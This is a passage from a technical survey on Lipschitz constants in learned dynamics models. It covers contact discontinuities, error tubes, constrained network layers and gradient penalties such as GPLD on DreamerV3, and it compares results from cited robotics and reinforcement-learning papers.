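Contact is the most serious difficulty. When a foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and if $f$ jumps while $g$ is continuous, $L$ is infinite. Adding a jump to the model helps only if the jump is in exactly the right place. If the environment jumps by 1 at $s = 0$ and the model jumps by 1 at $s = 0.01$, the difference is 1 throughout the gap and drops to 0 at both ends, so $L$ is infinite even though the model is nearly perfect. The estimate depends on how close two samples on either side of a jump are, and it keeps rising as the samples become denser. The obstacle tests don't address this, because they are designed to avoid contact.

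Noise has the same effect, since two samples with the same input and different outputs have an infinite slope between them. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, tried to estimate $L$ for a simulated quadrotor with added noise, a real CrazyFlie quadrotor and a real Clearpath Jackal wheeled robot. The extreme-value fit had no finite upper endpoint for any of the three, so the older method could not plan.

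The solution is to train a second network, $w(x,u)$, to predict a limit on the model's error at each state and action, including noise. An extreme-value fit then estimates how far the real error can exceed $w$, which is finite if the noise is bounded. The calculation still uses a Lipschitz constant, but for learned functions, which can be sampled as densely as needed. The CrazyFlie flew 20 plans three times each and always stayed within the predicted limits, while every flight planned by the baseline strayed too far and had to stop early. The Jackal completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. A planner that ignored tracking error when checking for obstacles had collisions in 6 of its 15 runs.

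One can also estimate the Lipschitz constant of the average dynamics and treat the noise separately. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) gives an estimator that adapts to various kinds of noise and needs little prior knowledge of the function.

### Error tubes for robots with fewer controls

Most robots have fewer controls than state coordinates and can't return to a plan in one step. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, handle these systems by learning a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which a feedback controller brings trajectories of the learned model together at some rate $\lambda$. Model error pushes the robot away from its plan while the controller pulls it back, and together these effects determine the width of a tube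 around the plan that should contain the real path. The tube is narrower near accurate training points, where the bound $e + Ld$ is smaller, and the planner can look for routes where it is narrow. To keep $L$ small, Chou et al. add a penalty to the model's training loss on how steeply the size of the error changes between training points.

They compared this method with four simpler ones on a simulated car, a quadrotor with two controls, and a rope with a 22-dimensional state that a robot drags by one end. The table shows how many runs had a real path that left the predicted tube.

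| Assumed model error | Plan stays in trusted region | Car | Quadrotor | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e + Ld$ | yes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 10 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 of 50 | 14 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0 of 31 | no plan found | 6 of 10 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 of 50 | 32 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| $e + Ld$ | no | 43 of 50 | 65 of 65 | 9 of 10 |

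Using the largest training error as the error bound everywhere was too cautious for the quadrotor, where it ruled out every plan, and not cautious enough for the rope. The last row shows the results when a planner uses the estimate of $L$ outside the region where it was computed.

The tubes can still grow, because model error reduces, in proportion to $L$, the rate at which the controller pulls the robot back. For the quadrotor, $L$ was only 0.007 and $\lambda$ was 0.09. The formula multiplies $L$ by about 21 to account for the distortion of the metric and the size of the feedback, so the net rate is about −0.06. The quadrotor's tube therefore widens exponentially, which limits how long a plan can be. For the rope, the net rate is about 0.02, so its tube can stay bounded.

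### Estimated constants in safe exploration

Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, not of the model error, to judge actions that an exploring robot has never tried. For each state and action, their algorithm keeps a set of next states that are still possible. When the robot observes a transition, the algorithm deletes every candidate for other states and actions that would require the dynamics to change faster than the assumed constant allows. It then finds the largest set of states and actions from which the robot can stay safe under every remaining candidate, lets the robot explore there, and repeats.

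The results are very sensitive to the assumed constant. On a double integrator, a point mass that the agent accelerates, the true constant is 1.73. The agent found all of the safe state–action pairs when the assumed constant was 1.73 or 1.90, but only 1.1% of them when it was 2.00. On a pendulum task, raising the assumed constant from 3 to 4 reduced the share from 52% to 8.6%. An overestimate is safe but can end exploration almost immediately. An underestimate can rule out an action's true outcome, which invalidates the safety guarantee.

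Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, without going below the true value. But a reasonable solution doesn't show that the constant is still high enough. They also suggest fitting an extreme-value distribution to recorded data. This has the weaknesses described above, and during exploration the data come only from the part of the space already known to be safe. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) likewise assumes a known constant, and justifies this by citing methods that estimate one from data. Its guarantee is deterministic only if the constant is correct, which a statistical estimate can't ensure.

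A good prior model might make exploration less sensitive to this choice. The algorithm could apply the Lipschitz condition to the prior model's error, $f - g$, instead of to $f$. The error's Lipschitz constant can be much smaller, and when it is, each observation would rule out more candidates. The agent would still have to assume a value for that constant in places it has not visited.

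## Limits on the weights: spectral normalisation and 1-Lipschitz layers

A designer can limit the Lipschitz constant of a model, though not of the environment, usually by limiting the constant of every layer. If the layers have constants of at most $c_1, \dots, c_n$, then by the composition rule the network's constant is at most their product, so the designer knows a global bound before training starts.

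### Penalties, normalisation and projection

The mildest method, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed, penalises the spectral norms. As Luo and colleagues describe it, training minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_2^2$$

This penalty shrinks a matrix only along its direction of greatest stretch, while weight decay shrinks all its singular values. The final bound depends on the balance between the two terms, so one has to compute it after training.

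Spectral normalisation fixes the bound in advance by replacing $W$ with $W/\|W\|_2$, which has norm 1. Multiplying the network's output by $K$ then gives a bound of $K$. But the method also enlarges small matrices. A layer with norm 0.2 grows fivefold, even if it ought to have little effect. Projection avoids this. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, applies it after every update:

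$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/c)}$$

A matrix with norm at most $c$ stays as it is, and any other shrinks until its norm is $c$.

Both normalisation and projection multiply the whole matrix by a single number. The matrix $W$ from the first section has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, and spectral normalisation divides both by 6.71, giving 1 and 0.33. The normalised matrix therefore stretches the second direction by only a third of what the limit allows.

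### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

The activation function can lose much more of the allowed slope. If every layer has norm at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient as backpropagation carries it from the output to the input. A ReLU neuron that is off sets its component of the gradient to zero, which shortens the gradient unless that component was already zero. The slope can therefore reach 1 only where every neuron with a nonzero component is on, but a network whose neurons are all on for every input is linear.

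In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) study networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are elementwise, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. They prove that if such a network has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. These networks therefore cannot compute $|x|$ at any depth.

They recommend MaxMin, which outputs the larger and then the smaller member of each pair of neurons. It only reorders its inputs, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and the gradient keeps its length. MaxMin computes $|x|$ with two weight matrices of norm 1:

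$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ -x \end{pmatrix} \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} |x| \\ -|x| \end{pmatrix} \;\mapsto\; |x|$$

Larger groups also work, and FullSort sorts the whole layer. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) points out that sorting can still compute ReLU, because sorting $x$ against a constant 0 returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as one of its outputs.

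Anil and colleagues tested how fully networks use the slope a Lipschitz limit allows by training 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate a Wasserstein distance whose true value was 1. The best 1-Lipschitz function would give exactly 1, so a lower estimate means the network is not using the full slope allowed. With 128 to 512 inputs and three or seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.46 to 0.60, MaxMin networks 0.72 to 0.95, and FullSort networks 1.00. This task is unusually hard for ReLU because the best function has slope 1 almost everywhere. On an ordinary task, classifying digits with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network's largest sensitivity was about 8.

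Falling short of the Lipschitz limit seems harmless for one pass through a classifier. But if a dynamics model with a limit of 1 also reached only 80% of it at each step, 30 steps would shrink every difference between states to about a thousandth of its original size. The predicted state of an undamped pendulum would then barely depend on where it started, and a gradient-based planner would receive almost no signal about early actions.

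### Orthogonal weights

To use the allowance in every direction, all the singular values of a square weight matrix must be 1, which makes it orthogonal. Björck's algorithm, which Anil and colleagues use, approaches the nearest orthogonal matrix by repeating

$$A \leftarrow A\left(I + \tfrac12\,(I - A^\top A)\right)$$

Each round changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. Starting from the normalised $W$, the singular value 1 does not change, and 0.33 rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999 over five rounds. The result is a rotation by about 27°. Anil and colleagues run two or three rounds per training step and 15 or more at the end, when the limit must hold tightly.

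Other methods produce an orthogonal matrix directly. They start from $B = W - W^\top$ and compute either the Cayley transform or the matrix exponential:

$$\left(I + \tfrac12 B\right)\left(I - \tfrac12 B\right)^{-1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad I + B + \tfrac12 B^2 + \cdots$$

The exponential can produce every rotation, but the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that reverses any direction. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) extends the Cayley transform to convolutions by applying it to the small matrix at each frequency of the filter.

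Anil and colleagues also estimated the distance between real handwritten digits and generated ones, where the true value is unknown but a higher estimate is closer to it. Their results separate the effect of the weights from that of the activation:

| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Either change alone raises the estimate by a little under half, and the two together more than double it.

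If a dynamics model has only square orthogonal layers and sorting activations, its Jacobian is orthogonal everywhere, so it can't represent friction or anything else that brings states together. Making the hidden layers wider than the state solves this, because the last layer can then discard part of the signal.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Exact orthogonality takes extra computation. According to *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), the Cayley transform needs a matrix inversion, and the exponential approach needs a singular value decomposition or a series expansion. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) instead rescales each column of the weight matrix:

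$$W\,T^{-1/2}, \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j \left|(W^\top W)_{ij}\right|$$

If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular, $W^\top W$ is diagonal and the rescaling gives every column length 1, so the rescaled matrix preserves the lengths of vectors. The more the columns overlap, the more the rescaling shrinks them. The rescaled matrix's spectral norm never exceeds 1, and computing the rescaling requires no iteration.

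Convex potential layers have a residual form:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The Jacobian is $I - 2WDW^\top/\|W\|_2^2$, where $D$ contains slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer never expands distances. With one neuron, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $-|h|$. ReLU is therefore wasteful only when the bound multiplies the norms of separate layers. SDP-based Lipschitz layers generalise this form by replacing $\|W\|_2^2$ with a trainable diagonal matrix, so each neuron has its own scale.

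Sandwich layers build the LipSDP condition into the weights:

$$h \;\mapsto\; \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I$$

$\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix, and a Cayley transform enforces the condition on $A$ and $B$. With $A = (1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$, $B = (1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, $\Psi = I$ and no bias, the layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$.

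Most comparisons of these layers use image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) reports accuracies of 75.6% to 78.5% for convex potential networks of four sizes, 74.6% for a Cayley network, and 76.2% to 78.0% for networks based on the exponential. Unconstrained networks get well over 90%, so limiting the constant affects accuracy more here than the choice of layer does.

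### The quadrature network

Kuang and colleagues go back to the norm product and change the activation so that the product wastes less. Each neuron outputs both a cosine and a sine, and a hidden layer followed by its weights computes

$$y \;\mapsto\; A\,\Lambda\cos(\Lambda^{-1}y) + B\,\Lambda\sin(\Lambda^{-1}y)$$

where $\Lambda$ is a trainable diagonal matrix of positive scales. As $y$ changes, each neuron's pair of outputs moves around a circle at exactly the speed of $y$, because $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$. No neuron is ever off. The bound is the norm of the first weight matrix times the norms of the combined matrices $(A\;\,B)$, and $\Lambda$ does not affect it.

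The design also absorbs the biases, which LipSDP ignores, into $A$ and $B$, using the identity $\sin(y+b) = \sin b\cos y + \cos b\sin y$. Two sine neurons half a cycle apart cancel, and in this form their combined weights are zero, so the bound is also zero.

Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers under ten limits from 10 to 100, using the adaptive penalty described earlier for the two networks with norm-product bounds. The table gives each method's training loss as a multiple of the quadrature network's:

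| Limit | Sandwich | Almost-orthogonal | Convex potential | SDP-based | Penalised ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 6.0 |
| 16.7 | 1.1 | 126 | 0.86 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| 35.9 | 4.7 | 609 | 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 656 | 35 | 280 | 1.8 |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and convex potential layers did at the three tightest. These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because the quadrature network's loss was already below $10^{-8}$ at a limit of 100, and every method classified between 98.05% and 98.79% of the test images correctly at every limit.

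Their second test is closer to the dynamics-model setting, because the input and output share a space and the Lipschitz limit is 1. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it, and let each network learn the quadratic distance that it must not expand. The quadrature network's reconstruction error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other networks beat it by more than 1%. For a dynamics model, learning the distance would be a systematic way to choose better units.

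Neither experiment involves dynamics, and each reported result comes from a single run. Sines and cosines are bounded, so the network's output is also bounded, and it can't continue a linear trend beyond the data unless it predicts changes and adds them to the current state.

### What limited models do for planning

The oldest evidence is from Asadi and colleagues, who trained 20 dynamics models on Cart Pole for each value of $k$, an upper limit on the size of the weights, and chose the model with the median validation error. They then trained a policy inside that model with the environment's real reward and tested it in the real environment. They repeated this on Pendulum with 10,000 transitions. In both tasks an intermediate $k$ gave the best policy.

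The constant $k$ that they call the Lipschitz constant is a limit on the weights. The matrix $W$ has no entry above 5 but has a spectral norm of 6.71, and the norms of several layers multiply. They did not measure the Lipschitz constants of the trained models. They also did not compare the limit with another regulariser, so the benefit may come from less overfitting rather than slower growth of errors.

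Younger limits four networks, which predict the next latent state, the reward, the value and the distance to the nearest hazard. In the two tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. Each network has a limit of 1.2, a limit of 1.5 or no limit. The planner replaces the networks with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats this up to 40 times.

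For this planner, the Jacobian must not change too quickly. Plain MaxMin fails here because its Jacobian jumps when the two members of a pair are equal. Younger smooths it, so that a pair $(a,b)$ gives

$$\tfrac12\left(a + b \pm \sqrt{(a-b)^2 + \delta^2}\right)$$

The smoothed version still has constant 1, but its curvature grows as $1/\delta$. If layer $i$ has norm at most $c_i$, the Jacobian of an $n$-layer network has a Lipschitz constant of at most

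$$\beta \le \frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\,\prod_{j\le i} c_j$$

and the linear approximation is wrong by at most $\beta r^2/2$ after a step of length $r$. For three layers that share a limit of 1.5 equally, with $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 104. A step of 0.1 could then have an error of 0.52. The Lipschitz limit alone gives a better bound of 0.3, because the function and its approximation can each change by at most 0.15. The curvature bound is the tighter one only for steps shorter than about 0.06. Younger notes that it describes a worst case, which requires the members of a pair to be nearly equal.

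With a limit of 1.5, the planner reached its cap of 40 iterations on 2–29% of steps in PointGoal1, depending on the safety margin, against 33–44% without a limit. In PointGoal2, it did so on 13–22% of steps with the limit and 19–35% without. Counting both limits, a limited model reached the cap less often in 18 of 20 comparisons. But the comparisons reuse the same six models, one for each task and limit, so they can't separate the effect of the limit from chance differences between training runs, as Younger acknowledges. The limit did not reduce the return, and it did not clearly improve safety. With a limit of 1.5, the planner failed in 21% of episodes, against 25% for two sampling planners. At the other two settings it failed slightly more often than they did, but none of these differences was significant.

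The results provide little information about compounding errors. A constant of 1.5 allows an error to grow by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ over 10 steps and about 192,000 over 30 steps, the length of the longest plans in the study. Even 1.2 allows a factor of 237 over 30 steps. Younger's discount factor is 0.99, so the value bound would require a constant below about 1.01. Younger uses the limits to control the linear approximation, not the growth of errors, and does not report the sensitivity along rollouts.

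The dynamics network has the form $z + g(z,a)$, so a Lipschitz bound of 1.5 on the whole network limits $g$ to 0.5. This limit covers the action as well as the state, so changing an action by one unit can move the next latent state by at most 0.5, or 0.2 under the tighter setting. If the limit is very tight, different actions could lead to predicted states too similar for the planner to tell its plans apart. The n-step theorem does not need the limit on actions, because it compares states under the same action.

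### The error a small constant forces

Recall that a model with too small a constant must misplace at least one of two outcomes. If two states a distance $d$ apart lead to outcomes a distance $D$ apart, the error of a $K$-Lipschitz model at one of them is at least

$$\frac{D - Kd}{2}$$

In a smooth environment, $D$ shrinks along with $d$, and a large enough $K$ removes the problem. In a collision, $D$ doesn't shrink with $d$. For example, a small puck sliding at 1 m/s towards the end of a wall bounces back at 1 m/s if it is half a millimetre to one side of the corner, and carries on if it is half a millimetre to the other side. The velocities differ by 2 m/s, although the starting positions differ by a millimetre. Contact timing has the same effect, since a falling ball that reaches the floor just before the end of a time step is already moving up when the step ends, while one that started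 a millimetre higher is still moving down.

The table shows the smallest possible error for the worse of the two pucks, the width of the strip around the corner where the velocity error must exceed 0.1 m/s, and the growth the constant permits over ten steps. Positions are in metres, and the values assume the model is accurate further from the corner on both sides.

| $K$ | Error at one of the pucks | Width of the strip | Growth over 10 steps |
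|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.999 m/s | 1.2 m | 58 |
| 20 | 0.99 m/s | 9 cm | $10^{13}$ |
| 200 | 0.90 m/s | 9 mm | $10^{23}$ |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.9 mm | $10^{33}$ |

Changing the units shifts the difficulty from one input to another. If positions are in millimetres and velocities stay in metres per second, the two pucks start one unit apart, so a constant of 2 would be enough for them. But with a time step of 0.05 seconds, a velocity change of 1 m/s then moves the next position by 50 units, which requires a constant of at least 50.

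The zero in the last row holds only for pucks a millimetre apart. As the two starting points approach the corner, $d$ goes to 0 and the smallest possible error goes to 1 m/s for every finite $K$. The one-step error $\Delta$ must therefore be at least 1 m/s for the n-step theorem's assumption to hold at the corner, however large the network. The average error can be much smaller. If pucks arrive evenly over a strip one metre wide, centred on the corner, the best $K$-Lipschitz prediction of the velocity has an average error of $1/K$ m/s, which is 0.05 for $K = 20$ and 0.005 for $K = 200$. Bounds based on average error suit such systems better, though a planner may still choose paths through the strip.

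Younger's experiments hardly test this case. Most contacts end the episode, and the training data stop there, so the model rarely has to predict what happens afterwards. The reward does jump by 1 when the robot reaches the goal, but Younger removes that bonus from the reward network's targets and leaves it to the value network.

### Residual models, mixtures and looser limits

Predicting the change in the state does not reduce the smallest possible error at a jump. The current states of the two pucks differ by only a millimetre, so the predicted changes must account for almost all of the 2 m/s difference. If the predicted change $g$ has constant $K_g$, the formula applies with $K = 1 + K_g$. A residual model helps elsewhere, because $g$ can be small when a time step changes the state only slightly. But the sum rule never gives a bound below 1. For the damped system $s' = s - 0.1s$, it gives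 1.1, although the true constant is 0.9.

A convex potential layer avoids part of this problem. If the action enters only through the bias,

$$s' = s - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^\top s + b(a)\big)$$

then the model never expands distances between states for any fixed action, and $b$ can depend on the action in any way at all. One such layer has a symmetric Jacobian and so can't rotate the state, but two can, since two reflections make a rotation.

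Another way to handle a jump is to combine several smooth functions in a mixture. Asadi and colleagues train such a model with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating which function produced each transition and refitting the functions. In a gridworld where two ghosts move at random, planning with the mixture beat planning with a model that predicts the average next state, because the ghosts' average position gives little information about where either ghost will be.

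This works for random ghosts but not for the puck, because the probabilities can't depend on the state. A mixture of "bounce" and "carry on" would make a bounce equally likely on both sides of the corner. Asadi and colleagues prove that such mixtures can represent any finite environment, but the component functions may then have to change abruptly between nearby states. If the probability of a bounce depends on the state, it has to change from 1 to 0 near the corner. Predictions with bounce probabilities $p$ and $q$ are at least $2|p-q|$ apart in Wasserstein distance, so making that change within a millimetre again requires a constant of about 2,000.

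A mixture therefore has the same smallest possible Wasserstein error as a single smooth model, but its errors are less misleading. Near the corner, a smooth deterministic model predicts that the puck almost stops, which never happens. In each sample from the mixture, the puck either bounces or carries on, and a planner can prepare for both.

The model can also have a hard switch between two smooth functions. This makes its global constant infinite, but the n-step argument still works with the constant of a single function as long as the true and predicted states are certain to be on the same side of the switch. The planner would have to keep its plans further from the switch than the accumulated error, or treat the two branches separately.

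The remaining option is a looser limit. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, suggest this for controllers, where a tight limit may be too restrictive. They also train networks as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable by decreasing along its trajectories. A tight limit doesn't hinder these networks, because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. A dynamics model can't be rescaled in this way, because its predictions would then be wrong.

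For the puck, raising $K$ from 1.5 to 20 narrows the inaccurate strip from 1.2 metres to 9 centimetres, but it also raises the permitted growth over ten steps from a factor of 58 to $10^{13}$. A limit that loose gives no useful guarantee over a plan, though it still affects training. The designer then has to find the best value by experiment, training models under several limits and comparing how their policies or plans perform in the real environment.

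## Penalties on the gradient at the training data

Weight constraints limit a model's slope at every input, including inputs it will never receive. A gradient penalty acts only at sampled points, usually the training data. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} \;+\; \lambda \times \big(\text{average of } R(J(x)) \text{ over the sampled points } x\big)$$

where $J(x)$ is the model's Jacobian at $x$, $R$ measures its size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

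Training can increase this term to improve accuracy, so the penalty does not guarantee a limit on the gradient even at the sampled points. Away from those points, it may have no effect. In the earlier model $0.9s + 50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$, the extra neuron is off at every training state, so it adds nothing to the Jacobian there and the penalty does not reduce its slope of 50.

### Four forms of penalty

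The two-sided penalty comes from Wasserstein GANs, which train an image generator against a second network called a critic. The best critic has a gradient of norm 1 along the lines that connect matched real and generated images. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) therefore penalises $(\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 - 1)^2$ at random points between real and generated images. The penalty suits a dynamics model badly. If friction halves a velocity at each step, the correct slope is 0.5, but the penalty pushes it towards 1.

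A one-sided penalty, $\max(0, \|J(x)\|_2 - K)^2$, acts only when the norm exceeds a chosen limit $K$. The squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of $J$, pulls every slope towards zero. For a function with one input and one output, and a limit of 1, the three penalties are:

| Penalty | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| One-sided | 0 | 0 | 1 |
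| Squared Frobenius norm | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Pulling the gradient towards zero makes a model's predictions depend less and less on the starting state over a rollout. Suppose the true dynamics are $s' = s$, the model is $s' = ws$, and the training states have a mean square of 1. The loss is $(w-1)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which is smallest at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $w$ is 0.91, and the difference between two states shrinks to 9% of its original size after 25 steps. A residual model can avoid this if the penalty covers only the predicted change, because the penalty then pulls the Jacobian of the whole step towards the identity.

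The fourth form uses an optimiser to search near each training point $x$ for the steepest direction, meaning a point $x'$ with a large ratio $\|f(x')-f(x)\|/\|x'-x\|$. The loss penalises any ratio above $K$. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2020) applied this to GAN critics. The search can find steep places just outside the data. For example, from a training state at 1, a search radius of 0.3 reaches 1.3, where the model with the extra neuron gives a ratio of about 17.6. But each search takes extra passes through the network and covers only the neighbourhood of the data.

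### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors

Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for every output, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of outputs. A random vector avoids this. Draw $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of $vv^\top$ is the identity. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[v^\top J^\top J v] = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(J^\top J\;\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\big) = \operatorname{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2$$

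A single product $Jv$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate. So does $J^\top\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a random vector with the same dimension as the output. Ordinary backpropagation computes $J^\top\epsilon$ as the gradient of the scalar $\epsilon\cdot f(x)$.

What the estimate measures is an average over directions, and models with the same average can have very different worst directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

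Both matrices have a squared Frobenius norm of 2, so the penalty is the same for both. Over 25 steps, the identity leaves every error unchanged, while the other matrix multiplies an error in its worst direction by about 4,500. The spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, so a strong enough penalty limits error growth in the worst direction, but it also reduces the matrix's effect in all other directions.

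The estimate is also noisiest when one direction dominates. With Gaussian probes in 64 dimensions, the estimate for the identity matrix has an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 11. For a matrix whose only non-zero entry is 8, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 91. Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) note in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* that probes with entries of ±1 have lower variance.

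Training needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative, so the software must store the intermediate results of both the forward and backward passes and differentiate through both. In a ReLU network, a small change in a bias doesn't alter the Jacobian at a point unless a neuron switches there, so the penalty can shrink the weights but provides no gradient for moving the kinks.

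Adding noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty, without the second differentiation. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the target stays clean, the expected squared error rises by about $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, plus a term that goes to zero as the prediction error goes to zero.

### GPLD: a penalty on DreamerV3's posterior

*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (Sonigra and Kumar, 2026) introduces GPLD, which adds a Frobenius penalty to DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on rollouts of a learned latent model. DreamerV3's latent state consists of a memory vector $h_t$, which a recurrent network updates, and 32 categorical variables $z_t$ with 16 classes each. An encoder turns each observation into a vector $e_t$, and a network called the posterior computes the class probabilities from $h_t$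 and $e_t$. Imagined rollouts have no observations, so another network, the prior, predicts the probabilities from $h_t$ alone.

Let $q_i$ be the posterior's probabilities for variable $i$. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\big\|J_{q_i}(h_t, e_t)\big\|_F^2$$

GPLD estimates each term with one random vector of ±1 entries, at a random half of the states in each batch.

Sonigra and Kumar justify the penalty with a finite environment in which nearby states should have similar transition probabilities. One can penalise the squared difference between two neighbours' transition probabilities, divided by the squared distance between the states. As the neighbours move closer, this ratio approaches $\|Ju\|^2$ for a unit vector $u$, and averaging over all directions in $d$ dimensions gives $\|J\|_F^2/d$.

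That argument is about transitions, but the posterior infers the current latent state from an observation. GPLD affects the transition prior only indirectly, through a term in DreamerV3's loss that trains the prior to match the posterior, so a smoother posterior gives the prior a smoother target. GPLD does not directly penalise the recurrent update of $h_t$, which every rollout applies repeatedly.

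A small slope at the data can also come from confident predictions. Suppose a variable has two classes, and the probability of the first is the sigmoid of $kx$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowers the slope at $x = \pm1$ from 0.20 to 0.0005, but raises it at $x = 0$ from 0.25 to 2.5. If all the data lie near ±1, this change lowers the penalty.

The strength of the penalty decays with the number of weight updates $T$:

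$$\lambda_T = \max\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + T/1000}},\; 0.001\right)$$

It falls to 0.05 after 99,000 updates. Reaching the floor of 0.001 would take about 250 million updates, far more than any of the runs used. Smoothing should help most early on, when the model has little data, and may hinder it later.

Sonigra and Kumar tested GPLD on 18 tasks from DeepMind Control, a set of simulated control problems, with physical quantities such as positions and velocities as inputs. After a million environment steps, its return was on average 17.7% higher than DreamerV3's. On the six tasks they class as more complex, the average gain was 34.6%:

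| Task | DreamerV3 | GPLD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 673 | 763 | 13% |
| hopper-hop | 82 | 197 | 141% |
| hopper-stand | 684 | 731 | 7% |
| walker-run | 459 | 627 | 37% |
| walker-stand | 943 | 958 | 2% |
| walker-walk | 878 | 946 | 8% |

Hopper-hop dominates both averages because DreamerV3 scores so low on it. A 116-point gain there is a 141% improvement, while a 169-point gain on walker-run is 37%. Without hopper-hop, the mean gain is about 10% over the other 17 tasks and 13% over the other five in the table. The median over all 18 tasks is 7.3%, and the average raw return rises by the same percentage, from 704 to 756. GPLD scored higher on 17 of the 18 tasks, though sometimes by less than a point, so a modest improvement is probably real. Most results come from five training runs per method, and scores vary a lot between runs. DreamerV3's standard deviation on hopper-hop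 is 79, almost as large as its mean.

Two quadruped tasks outside the 18 needed longer training, and GPLD reached high returns earlier on both over 4 million steps. The average gain was smaller with image inputs. GPLD finished ahead on walker-run and quadruped-run, but on hopper-hop it learned more slowly at first and caught up later. Sonigra and Kumar suspect that it is difficult to learn visual representations and smooth dynamics at the same time. When they initialised both agents with the encoder and decoder from a trained DreamerV3, GPLD did better on the two tasks they tried.

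In the GPLD ablations, penalising the posterior alone worked about as well as, or better than, penalising the prior or both. Applying the penalty to more of the batch did not consistently help, and a constant penalty did worse than a decaying one. Each network's sensitivity was also measured by perturbing its inputs and dividing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its original and perturbed output probabilities by the size of the perturbation. GPLD lowered this sensitivity for the posterior, and in several cases for the prior. Some of the reduction could come from a change in the scale of $e_t$, which would not change any prediction.

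The default setting took 1.51 times as long as DreamerV3. A run with half the initial penalty strength, which needs the same number of derivatives, took 1.23 times as long. Sonigra and Kumar attribute the difference to their machines and consider 1.2 to 1.3 more typical.

### Penalising the recurrent update

Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, penalise the recurrent update, which GPLD does not penalise. They add 0.01 times the Frobenius norm of the update's Jacobian to the loss of DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, and estimate the norm with one random projection.

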